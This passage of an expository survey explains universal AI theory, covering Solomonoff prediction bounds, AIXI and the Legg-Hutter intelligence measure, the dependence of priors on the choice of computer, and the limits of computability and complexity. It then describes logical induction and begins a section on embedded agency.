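The agent updates on an observation by eliminating every program that predicted something else and scaling up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k continues it with 10, but the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and continues it with 58. If the second rule takes 20 more bits to write, it starts with about a millionth of the first rule's weight. If the next number is 58, the agent eliminates the first rule and keeps the second.

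A program can also output probabilities, such as a 30% chance of snow on the pass each morning. Updating then multiplies the program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened.

Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence, and the predictor always bets on whichever next bit has more weight. Every wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so after n mistakes at most 2^−n is left. The observations never rule out the true program, so at least its weight of 2^−K is left. Therefore n can't be larger than K. For example, a sequence generated by a 100-bit program causes at most 100 mistakes, however long it continues.

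If the process is random, no predictor can stop making mistakes, but Solomonoff proved a similar limit in 1978 on errors in the probabilities. Let μₜ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let ξₜ be the probability that the mixture of programs gives it. Then

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

The sum runs over all time steps, E is the average under the true process, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For K(μ) = 100, the total is at most 34.7. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors of that size or larger is at most about 3,500, even in an endless sequence.

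All of this depends on the choice of computer, but the effect is limited. Any universal computer can imitate another with a translating program, so changing computers adds at most that program's fixed length to K. The bound also assumes that the true process is computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for that process is longer than m bits, the bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

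### From predicting to acting

AIXI uses the same prior, but its programs take the agent's actions as input and return an observation and a reward at each step. The reward is a number that replaces a utility function, and the agent tries to get as much of it as possible. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. Even if the animal only wants treats, a trainer can set it almost any task by choosing when to give them.

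The formula, which Hutter discusses in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), gives the action at step k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

where the last sum includes only programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward at the present step, k |
| m | The last step the agent cares about |
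| U | The universal computer |
| q | A program for an environment |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) | The observations and rewards that q returns if the agent takes actions a₁ to aₘ |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| Σ(oₖrₖ) | A sum over every observation and reward that could come next |
| max(aₘ) | The value of the best action at step m |
| arg max(aₖ) | The action with the highest value at step k |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that would produce one complete history, meaning everything that has happened so far plus one possible future. Programs that contradict the past are left out of the sum, so updating on observations takes no separate step. The square brackets contain the rewards in that possible future. Working backwards from step m, the formula alternates between summing over the environment's possible responses and choosing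 the agent's best action. The weights don't add up to 1, but scaling them to do so would multiply the value of every action by the same number and leave the choice unchanged.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture of all the environments. AIXI is Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent with Solomonoff's weights as its probabilities for the environments. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, and none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself, but we can still ask what it would do in a small case.

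### Two levers

An agent has ten pulls on a machine with a red lever and a blue lever. In environment A, red pays 1 on every pull and blue pays nothing. Environment B reverses these payoffs. The shortest program for A is 3 bits long and the shortest for B is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. If these are the only two possibilities, the relative weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

On a second universal computer, A takes 5 bits and B takes 3. The levers work as before, but the relative weights of A and B are 0.2 and 0.8.

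| Policy | Total in A | Total in B | Expected total, first computer | Expected total, second computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Always blue | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Red first, then switch if it pays nothing | 10 | 9 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Blue first, then switch if it pays nothing | 9 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.8 |

The best policy starts with red on the first computer and with blue on the second. This difference hardly matters when one pull reveals which environment the agent is in and the agent can then switch levers. But suppose pulling the wrong lever permanently jams the machine. On the first computer, red is then worth 8 and blue is worth 2, so AIXI pulls red. If it is in environment B, that pull reveals the mistake but also jams the machine, so AIXI gets nothing on any of the ten pulls.

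### Scoring every agent on one scale

The formula that Legg and Hutter made from their definition of intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. Υ is the Greek letter upsilon. AIXI gets the highest possible score, as long as it uses the same computer as the measure.

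If each successful pull in the original lever game gives a reward of 0.1, the total reward is at most 1. On the first computer, the game then contributes 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.9 = 0.153 to the Υ of the policy that starts with red and switches if necessary, and 0.144 to the Υ of the one that starts with blue. On the second computer, the two scores are swapped.

Breadth matters a lot to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below a very crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and takes a random action 10% of the time. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in even the simplest environments where the learner picks up something. An environment's weight depends on how complex it is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment could give the full reward whatever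 the agent does.

The measure also depends on how rewards are weighted over time. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another averages only 0.2 for 80 steps while it explores, then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter let each environment set the timing of its rewards, which can't total more than 1. Others discount rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay, and the choice of factor can change which agent scores higher.

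### What the theorems guarantee

AIXI is optimal on average under its own prior, almost by definition, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the player the note until the 13th, when the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes". Any sensible player who doesn't know this would say "yes" again, and AIXI presumably would too.

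AIXI also learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring. Leike and Hutter state that while AIXI follows that policy, the difference between the reward it expects and the true expected value approaches zero with probability one. They add that AIXI generally doesn't learn what would have followed from actions it never takes.

A third result is that if some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment of a given class, AIXI with a prior over that class can too. This covers some environments where every mistake can be corrected, as long as the agent looks further and further ahead as time goes on. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the condition, because it includes both versions of the machine that jams, and every policy jams at least one of them.

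Hutter had hoped for a weaker guarantee, that AIXI's average shortfall from the best possible policy would approach zero in every computable environment. In 2010, Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it doesn't always do so, because AIXI can stop exploring. The same problem affects any agent of this kind with a fixed prior.

On a third kind of machine, for example, a green lever always pays 0.6. An orange lever either pays 1 on every pull or jams the machine permanently on the first pull, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Orange is worth 0.5 per pull on average, so the agent pulls green. Green pays the same in both cases, so the agent learns nothing about orange and keeps choosing green. If orange would have paid 1, the agent misses out on 0.4 per pull forever.

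Kim and Lee cite a more general result that Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011. For any policy that never acts at random, there is a computable environment in which the shortfall keeps returning to almost a quarter of the maximum reward, no matter how long the agent learns.

### Universal priors that go wrong

Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen computer can do much more damage. For any computable policy, such as "always take the valley road", they construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then choose a universal computer on which this environment has a very short program. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

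The construction's parameter ε controls the strength of the dogma. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has a relative weight of 0.91 and the ordinary mixture has 0.09. The two make identical predictions as long as the traveller keeps to the valley road, so the weights never change. Suppose staying on the road is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it is worth at most 0.09, even if the pass would bring the highest possible reward every day. AIXI with this prior stays in the valley unless the expected value of staying falls to about 0.1 or less. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

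Their indifference prior works on an agent that maximises reward over a fixed number of steps. Each program begins with a string of random bits, one for each step, and a 1 swaps the two levers on that step. Every string has the same weight, so each pull is equally likely to have either lever's effect, whatever has happened before. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length from doing anything.

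These results also undermine Υ. Whichever computer defines the scale, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its prior is based on some other computer. And for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some computer defines a scale on which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense depends on the choice of computer.

Hutter had also proved AIXI optimal in a sense defined without the prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is optimal in this sense. Wherever a rival policy first acts differently, some environment rewards the original action forever and punishes the rival's.

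The choice of computer does much more harm here than in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so evidence can correct a bad prior. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior makes an action look disastrous, it never takes that action, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. Genewein and colleagues describe "Universal AI" as the endpoint of machine intelligence and as well understood in theory. The mathematics is clear, but it defines a different endpoint for each computer.

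### Choosing a better computer, or exploring more

One reply is that nobody would choose these computers. The one used to define the indifference prior has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime, and Leike and Hutter agree that both kinds are unnatural. However, it is hard to say what makes a computer natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight computers by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

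Another proposal is to accept only computers with short translators to and from some standard one. Leike and Hutter point out that someone must then choose the standard. The test also may not exclude much. By their estimates, the computer behind a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of 7 bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" can be described briefly.

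Others have changed the agent. Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to AIXI, and its average shortfall does approach zero in every computable environment, whichever computer supplies the prior. But it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose a great deal of reward. In the orange-lever game, it would have to risk jamming the machine. An agent can also meet the standard just by jamming the machine, because all policies then earn nothing and there is no shortfall left. Elliot Catt and his co-authors at Google DeepMind mention a proof that agents which meet such standards are certain to die.

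They prefer to keep optimality under the prior as the standard, despite its problems. The orange lever example partly supports this. An agent with good reason to believe there is a 50% chance of disaster is right to leave the lever alone, even if pulling it would have turned out better. In that case, Orseau's theorem shows only that the best choice given the evidence can differ forever from the best choice in hindsight. The dogmatic prior is more troubling because the agent's fear comes from the choice of computer and has no basis in evidence, yet the agent still counts as optimal under the prior.

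### Is simplicity a reason for belief?

Solomonoff's weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter call this the rational thing to do and point out that intelligence tests reward it. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10.

The economists Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to define intelligence through decisions in many environments but reject the razor. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning has arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, but these concern the amount of computing required and how well predictions carry over to new data. Dominitz and Manski cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of the razor, which explicitly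 avoids assuming that the truth is simple.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the charge of vagueness applies to the choice of computer but not to program length, which is exact once someone has chosen the computer. On the second objection, the razor has some justification. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so under any prior all sufficiently long programs must have tiny weights. In this weak sense, every prior eventually favours simplicity. But a prior could still give most of its weight to one particular thousand-bit program, and this argument gives no reason to prefer a 3-bit program to a 5-bit one.

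Dominitz and Manski's main concern is ignorance that more data of the same sort can't remove. If the people who refuse to answer a survey differ from those who answer, a larger survey with the same response rate won't reveal how. And no one can observe what treatment A would have done for a patient who received treatment B. Researchers fill such gaps with assumptions, and Dominitz and Manski think that putting a prior over the possible assumptions usually means claiming more knowledge than anyone has. AIXI is in the same position with a lever it never pulls, and Solomonoff's bound doesn't help because it covers only predictions the agent gets to check.

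An agent could instead choose without any weights, for example by minimizing its largest possible regret. If the wrong lever jams the machine, always pulling red risks losing all 10. Tossing a coin for the first pull and then staying with that lever gives an expected total of 5 in either environment, so the largest expected loss is 5. This rule depends on which environments someone lists, though not on the length of any program. An agent following it also ignores any good reason to think one environment is more likely.

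### Replacing planning with self-prediction

AIXI learns about its environment, but it chooses its policy by searching every possible future. With two actions and four possible observations at each step, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences for the next ten steps, and AIXI restarts the search after every observation. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an alternative, Self-AIXI, that replaces most of the search with prediction.

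Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One, ξ, covers environments, as in AIXI. The other, ζ, covers policies, and it treats the agent's own past actions as data from which to predict its future ones. For each action a available after the history h, the agent estimates Q(h, a), the reward it should expect if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate:

π(h) = arg max(a) Q(h, a)

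The agent optimises only its present action and predicts its later ones. The action it picks is at least as good, by its own estimates, as the one ζ predicted. That action then becomes part of the history, so ζ learns to predict slightly better behaviour, which improves the next estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar, because people plan without knowing which strategy they will finally follow.

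Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, but they have to assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means the agent doesn't fall much further short of AIXI after actions it doesn't usually take than after its usual ones. Kim and Lee consider the assumption unjustified.

An example of a traveller with an odd self-model shows what can go wrong without it. The traveller can take a valley road worth 6, or climb a pass to a fork where left is worth 10 and right is worth nothing. The traveller knows all this and would turn left at the fork. But the self-model ζ gives equal weight to two policies, which both take the valley road and differ only in which way they would turn at the fork. The pass therefore seems to be worth 5, so the traveller takes the valley road. This choice fits both policies equally well, so their weights stay equal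 and the traveller never takes the pass, which AIXI would take on the first day.

Kim and Lee fix this by making the agent act at random now and then. Suppose both the traveller and the policies in ζ choose at random 10% of the time. Sooner or later the traveller ends up on the pass and, most likely, turns left. That turn raises the weight of the left-turning policy from 50% to 95%. The pass now seems worth about 9, and the traveller starts using it. Kim and Lee prove, without the disputed assumption, that this change brings Self-AIXI close to optimal performance. It never becomes fully optimal, because it keeps making random choices.

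In a small trial of computable approximations, Catt and colleagues' self-predicting agent beat a planning agent in three environments and tied with it in two. So prediction can replace much of AIXI's search, although the agent must still steer by comparing the actions available now. The agent also needs a prior over policies, and its mixture over environments still depends on the choice of computer. It keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

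Kim and Lee describe an agent called AIQI that has no explicit model of the environment. It predicts only the total reward that will follow each action, and it usually picks the action with the highest prediction but sometimes acts at random. They prove that its shortfall eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance if its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on the agent's own future behavior.

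Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents doesn't rule out AIQI, because their theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals, and AIQI pursues a single stream of reward. Having no model is a disadvantage when AIQI has to learn from a history that some other policy produced. AIXI can learn to act optimally from such a history whenever any policy could, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes can't, because it learns how well each action turns out when the other policy chooses the actions that follow.

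## Proofs of what no computation can do

No program can match the limit on mistakes that holds for Solomonoff's predictor. The proof uses a second program that runs any given predictor, reads each guess and writes down the opposite, so every guess is wrong.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Let 1 stand for a morning when the pass is open and 0 for a morning when snow blocks it. A simple predictor picks whichever has happened more often, and picks 1 if they are tied.

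| Morning | Record so far | Prediction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 0 | 1 |

The record continues 010101…, an obvious pattern, yet the predictor is wrong every day. A better predictor might repeat whatever happened two mornings earlier, guessing 1 on the first two mornings. It makes only one mistake on 010101…, but the same procedure now produces 00110011…, and the new predictor is wrong every day too.

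The procedure works against any program that always produces a guess. A second program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output, so the sequence is computable too. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. The argument doesn't contradict Solomonoff's guarantee, because no program can carry out his predictor. Reversing the predictor's bets gives a sequence that no program can generate, so his guarantee doesn't cover that sequence.

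In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against the inductive rules that Rudolf Carnap was trying to construct. Putnam wanted a rule that a program could carry out and that would eventually predict any computable pattern that holds, and he showed that no rule can do both. Solomonoff's predictor meets the second requirement, but no program can carry it out.

Forecasters who give probabilities face the same problem. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the pass is open on about 70% of the mornings when they gave it a 70% chance. Suppose snow blocks the pass whenever the forecast is above 50%, and leaves it open otherwise. The pass is then open on none of the 70% mornings and all of the 40% mornings. David Oakes and Philip Dawid published arguments of this kind in 1985. Shane Legg cites Dawid in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) and adds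 that a predictor gains little by guessing at random, because a program can estimate which guess is less likely and make that the next bit. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

### How complex a good predictor must be

The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. If flipping each predicted bit takes c extra bits of program, a 100-bit predictor fails completely on some sequence that a program of 100 + c bits can generate. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long.

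He also shows that about n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough. His predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all these programs side by side until that many have produced enough output, ignores the rest, and copies one whose output matches the record so far. Finding the number is difficult because no general procedure can determine which programs run forever.

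Legg also proves that, for large n, no consistent formal system can prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of up to n bits. Otherwise, a short program could search the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. The program would then be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor that learns all these sequences has no short description. Legg puts the limit at around n = 1,000, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, for reasonable choices of formal system and computer.

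These results apply to predictors guaranteed to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning. The sequences that need complex predictors take extremely long to generate. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program produces in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n observations, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first that fits the observations. This search takes up to about 4 trillion steps after 20 observations, and 6 × 10⁶⁰ after 100.

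So if a program could simulate the process that brings snow to the pass at any reasonable speed, the obstacle to a simple predictor learning it is the amount of computation the search requires, not the diagonal argument.

### Which versions of AIXI a program can approach

Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) applies the diagonal argument to agents. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then run an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 on every step after the agent first does something else.

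AIXI learns to predict the rewards of following its own policy, so it comes to expect almost none. But this environment started with some weight, say one in a million, and its predictions have all been right, so its weight never falls. Departing from the policy always has an expected reward of at least a millionth of the maximum. Once AIXI expects less than that from carrying on, departing is the better action. This contradicts the assumption that the program was computing AIXI's best actions.

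A program may still approach an answer that it can't compute. No program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. But someone can run the program in question, answer "no" while it is running and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up right, although nobody can be sure that a "no" is final. A function is limit computable if some program gives provisional answers that eventually settle on the function's value. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

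Their results depend on the version of the agent:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Not computable; may not be limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an endless future, original definition | Not limit computable on some universal computers | Not limit computable on some universal computers |
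| AIXI with an endless future, revised definition | Not computable; may not be limit computable | Limit computable |

An agent that knows its environment can compute nearly optimal actions, so AIXI's uncomputability comes from its prior over all environments, not from planning ahead.

A small margin helps because two roads can have exactly the same value, and a program that compares ever-better estimates might then switch between them forever. If the program may take either road when their values are within 0.01 of each other, it can keep its current choice until the other looks clearly better, and it eventually stops switching. The margin can shrink over time, so the program loses little value by allowing it.

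The original definition fails for another reason. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing observations, as if the world had ended, and the original formula for an endless future counts only rewards in worlds that continue. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 and ends the world, while the other brings a tiny reward and then zero reward forever. Under the original formula, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Their revised formula counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the larger one, and a program can approach near-optimal actions under this formula in the limit.

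*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for an agent based on Lattimore's BayesExp.

### Testing a claim about approximation from below

Genewein and colleagues write that algorithms can approximate AIXI "from below" and are guaranteed to improve with more computing. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define "from below" strictly, to mean that a program produces estimates that never fall and that approach the true value.

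Solomonoff's prior meets this definition. A longer search finds more programs that produce a given record, and each one adds to the record's probability. At the start of an agent's life, the expected reward of a complete plan behaves the same way if rewards are never negative. A search could keep the plan with the highest minimum expected reward established so far. That minimum would never fall, and it would approach AIXI's expected reward.

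This no longer works once the agent has a history. The agent must divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history, and this total also rises during the search. Suppose that after an hour the total is 0.010, of which 0.006 belongs to programs that give a reward of 1 for taking the pass and the rest to programs that give a reward of 0. The pass seems to be worth 0.6. In the second hour, the search finds another program that fits the history, with a weight of 0.005 and a reward of 0 for the pass. The estimate falls to 0.006 ÷ 0.015 = 0.4. If the valley road still seems to be worth 0.5, the action that looks best changes from the pass to the valley road.

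The claim is therefore right about the guaranteed value of plans made at the outset. For AIXI's actions over its lifetime, it is right only about versions that are near-optimal and limit computable, and only in the long run, because more computing can make the next action worse before it makes it better. No program can always work out how much computing is enough. If it could, it could also compute near-optimal actions, and Leike and Hutter prove that on some universal computers no program can do that. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the practical problem that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence.

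Wyeth and Hutter point out that there is a better result for a variant of AIXI built for agents that predict each other. This variant has an algorithm that uses random numbers and gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it.

### Problems that a program can solve, but slowly

A known, finite problem can also be out of reach because solving it takes too long. One example is inference in Bayesian networks, which means working out the probabilities of some variables after observing others. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how variables depend on one another, with a table of each variable's probabilities given the variables that point to it. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly.

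For example, suppose each of 50 roads is open with probability one half, and a parcel arrives only if 200 conditions all hold. A typical condition is "road 3 is open, or road 17 is closed, or road 40 is open". The network fits on a large sheet of paper, but there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of open and closed roads. The chance that the parcel arrives is above zero only if at least one combination meets every condition. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-hard problem, and a fast method of exact inference would solve it.

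Cooper's result applies to methods that must give exact answers for every network. It implies that any such method is slow on some networks if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Fast exact methods exist for some kinds of network, such as those with only one path between any two variables and few arrows into each variable.

Approximation also helps. By simulating 10,000 mornings and counting arrivals, someone can usually estimate the parcel's chance of arriving to within a percentage point. They would miss a chance of one in 10¹⁵, but that would rarely affect a decision. Approximation is harder when the parcel has arrived against those odds and someone wants to know whether road 3 was open, because the simulation would almost never produce an arrival to examine. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating such conditional probabilities is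 also NP-hard in the worst case.

Planning has a similar range of results, and how much the agent can see makes a large difference:

| Problem | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state | Solvable in polynomial time | The description lists every state |
| The agent sees part of the state, with a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | There are no more steps than the length of the description |
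| The agent sees part of the state, with no time limit | Undecidable | The question is whether some plan exceeds an exact threshold |

In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the two results for planning with a limited number of steps. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and computer scientists believe that they take exponential time. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved the undecidability result, which means that no program can answer every case, even with unlimited time.

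Suppose a traveller moves among 20 places, with two actions available at each, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Everything after step 44 makes up less than 1% of the total, so a near-optimal plan needs to cover only 44 steps. If the traveller can see where they are, each step of planning takes about 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 multiplications, or 35,200 in all. If fog hides their location and they receive one of two possible observations at each step, the best action can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and there are 4⁴⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁶, such histories.

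Discounting the future makes near-optimal planning computable, though the computation may be too slow to be practical. Madani and his co-authors found that without discounting, even approximating the best plan's value is undecidable.

All these proofs concern methods that must handle every case, including those designed to be difficult. Genewein and colleagues observe that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than the worst case requires, which is a reason not to read hardness results as limits on what an agent can do with the problems it actually meets. Those problems may still be hard, though. When the improbable parcel arrives, for example, a good general method suddenly stops working.

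### Knowing every consequence

Even with a complete map, a real traveller may be unsure for years which tour of 30 villages is shortest, because there are about 3 × 10³² possible orders in which to visit them. An ideal rational agent would have no uncertainty, because the map determines the answer and the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience.

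The ordinary laws of probability require logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it holds in every case where 1 + 1 = 2. Under those laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

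Dutch book arguments require the same omniscience. Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 10% and will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if the digit is a 7, for a certain gain of 90 cents, and sells it otherwise, for a certain gain of 10 cents. Only someone who knows every logical fact is safe from every such bookmaker. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by Garrabrant and the same colleagues, credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with this objection.

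### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting the bookmakers. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. By day n, it might have proved every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

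Traders are programs that read the prices each day and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose each claim is that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits are so far along that no trader can calculate them before the slow process does. If the price stays at 20 cents and about one claim in ten proves true, a trader who sells a share in each makes an average of 10 cents a share, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. If some trader knew a fast way to find the digits, the price of each claim would have to approach $0 or $1 instead.

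Many claims are never proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proof would measure whether a claim is provable, not whether it is true. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the basic rules for words such as "and" and "not". A share in a claim and a share in its negation are together worth $1 under every such assignment, even if neither claim is provable, so in the long run their prices must add up to $1.

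Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market. The construction has four steps:

1. List all the permitted traders. A program can do this by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit.
2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scale down any trade that could lose more than that.
3. Combine all of these into one large trading firm, in which trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The firm can never lose more than Σ 2^(−k−b) b = $2.
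4. Each day, search for prices at which the firm's trades gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The permitted gain shrinks fast enough that the total stays limited.

If any trader could exploit the market, so could the firm, because the firm contains a fixed share of that trader. The prices prevent the firm from exploiting the market, so no trader can.

The search for prices succeeds only if traders respond to prices smoothly. The claim "This claim's price today is below 50 cents" is true if the price is 49 cents and false if it is 50. A trader that always bought below 50 and sold at 50 or above would make money at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such sudden switches, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

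The sequence that defeated every computable predictor is made of claims like this one, because each bit depends on the market's forecast of that bit. The market ends up pricing these claims close to 50 cents. Someone who could see which side of 50 each price fell on would know the answer every time, so the market is badly calibrated at that level of detail. But no trader can react to so fine a difference, so traders can't exploit the miscalibration.

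### What the market guarantees, and what it costs

Several guarantees follow from the rule against exploitation:

- The price of each claim settles. If the price of an unproved conjecture kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each time.
- The prices to which the market settles obey the laws of probability. If one claim implies another, for example, the second is at least as probable.
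- Only claims that follow from the theory settle at $1, and only those that contradict it settle at 0.
- For sequences of bits about which the theory says nothing, the final probabilities are at least a fixed fraction of Solomonoff's. This doesn't conflict with the diagonal argument, because a program can compute each day's prices but not the prices to which they settle.

The market also learns patterns before the slow process can prove them. If a program only ever outputs even numbers, and a trader can spot this, the prices come to reflect it before each run finishes.

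No program can compute how long the guarantees take to hold for each claim. Suppose a program could compute a deadline by which a claim's price would be permanently above 99 cents if the claim were a theorem, and could do the same for any level closer to $1. One could then decide whether any claim is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day after some deadline when the price was still too low. The search would always end, because every theorem has a proof, and the price of every other claim settles below $1 and so eventually misses some deadline. But no method can decide what is provable in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs, so no such program exists.

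Until the prices settle, they can also contradict one another, and a bookmaker with more computing time than the traders can make money from them. The polynomial time limit on the traders could be replaced with a stricter one, which would give a faster market that misses more patterns.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it wastes computing resources. It also makes no decisions, even about what to compute next. Given enough days, a traveller could use it to get excellent probabilities for every claim about the 30 villages, but it has no way to prioritise the question of which village to visit first over the digits of π.

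## Proofs about agents that are part of the world they predict

The environments in AIXI's prior take its actions as input, but none of them contains the machinery that chooses those actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to playing a video game. A player called Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that give the best results. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it.

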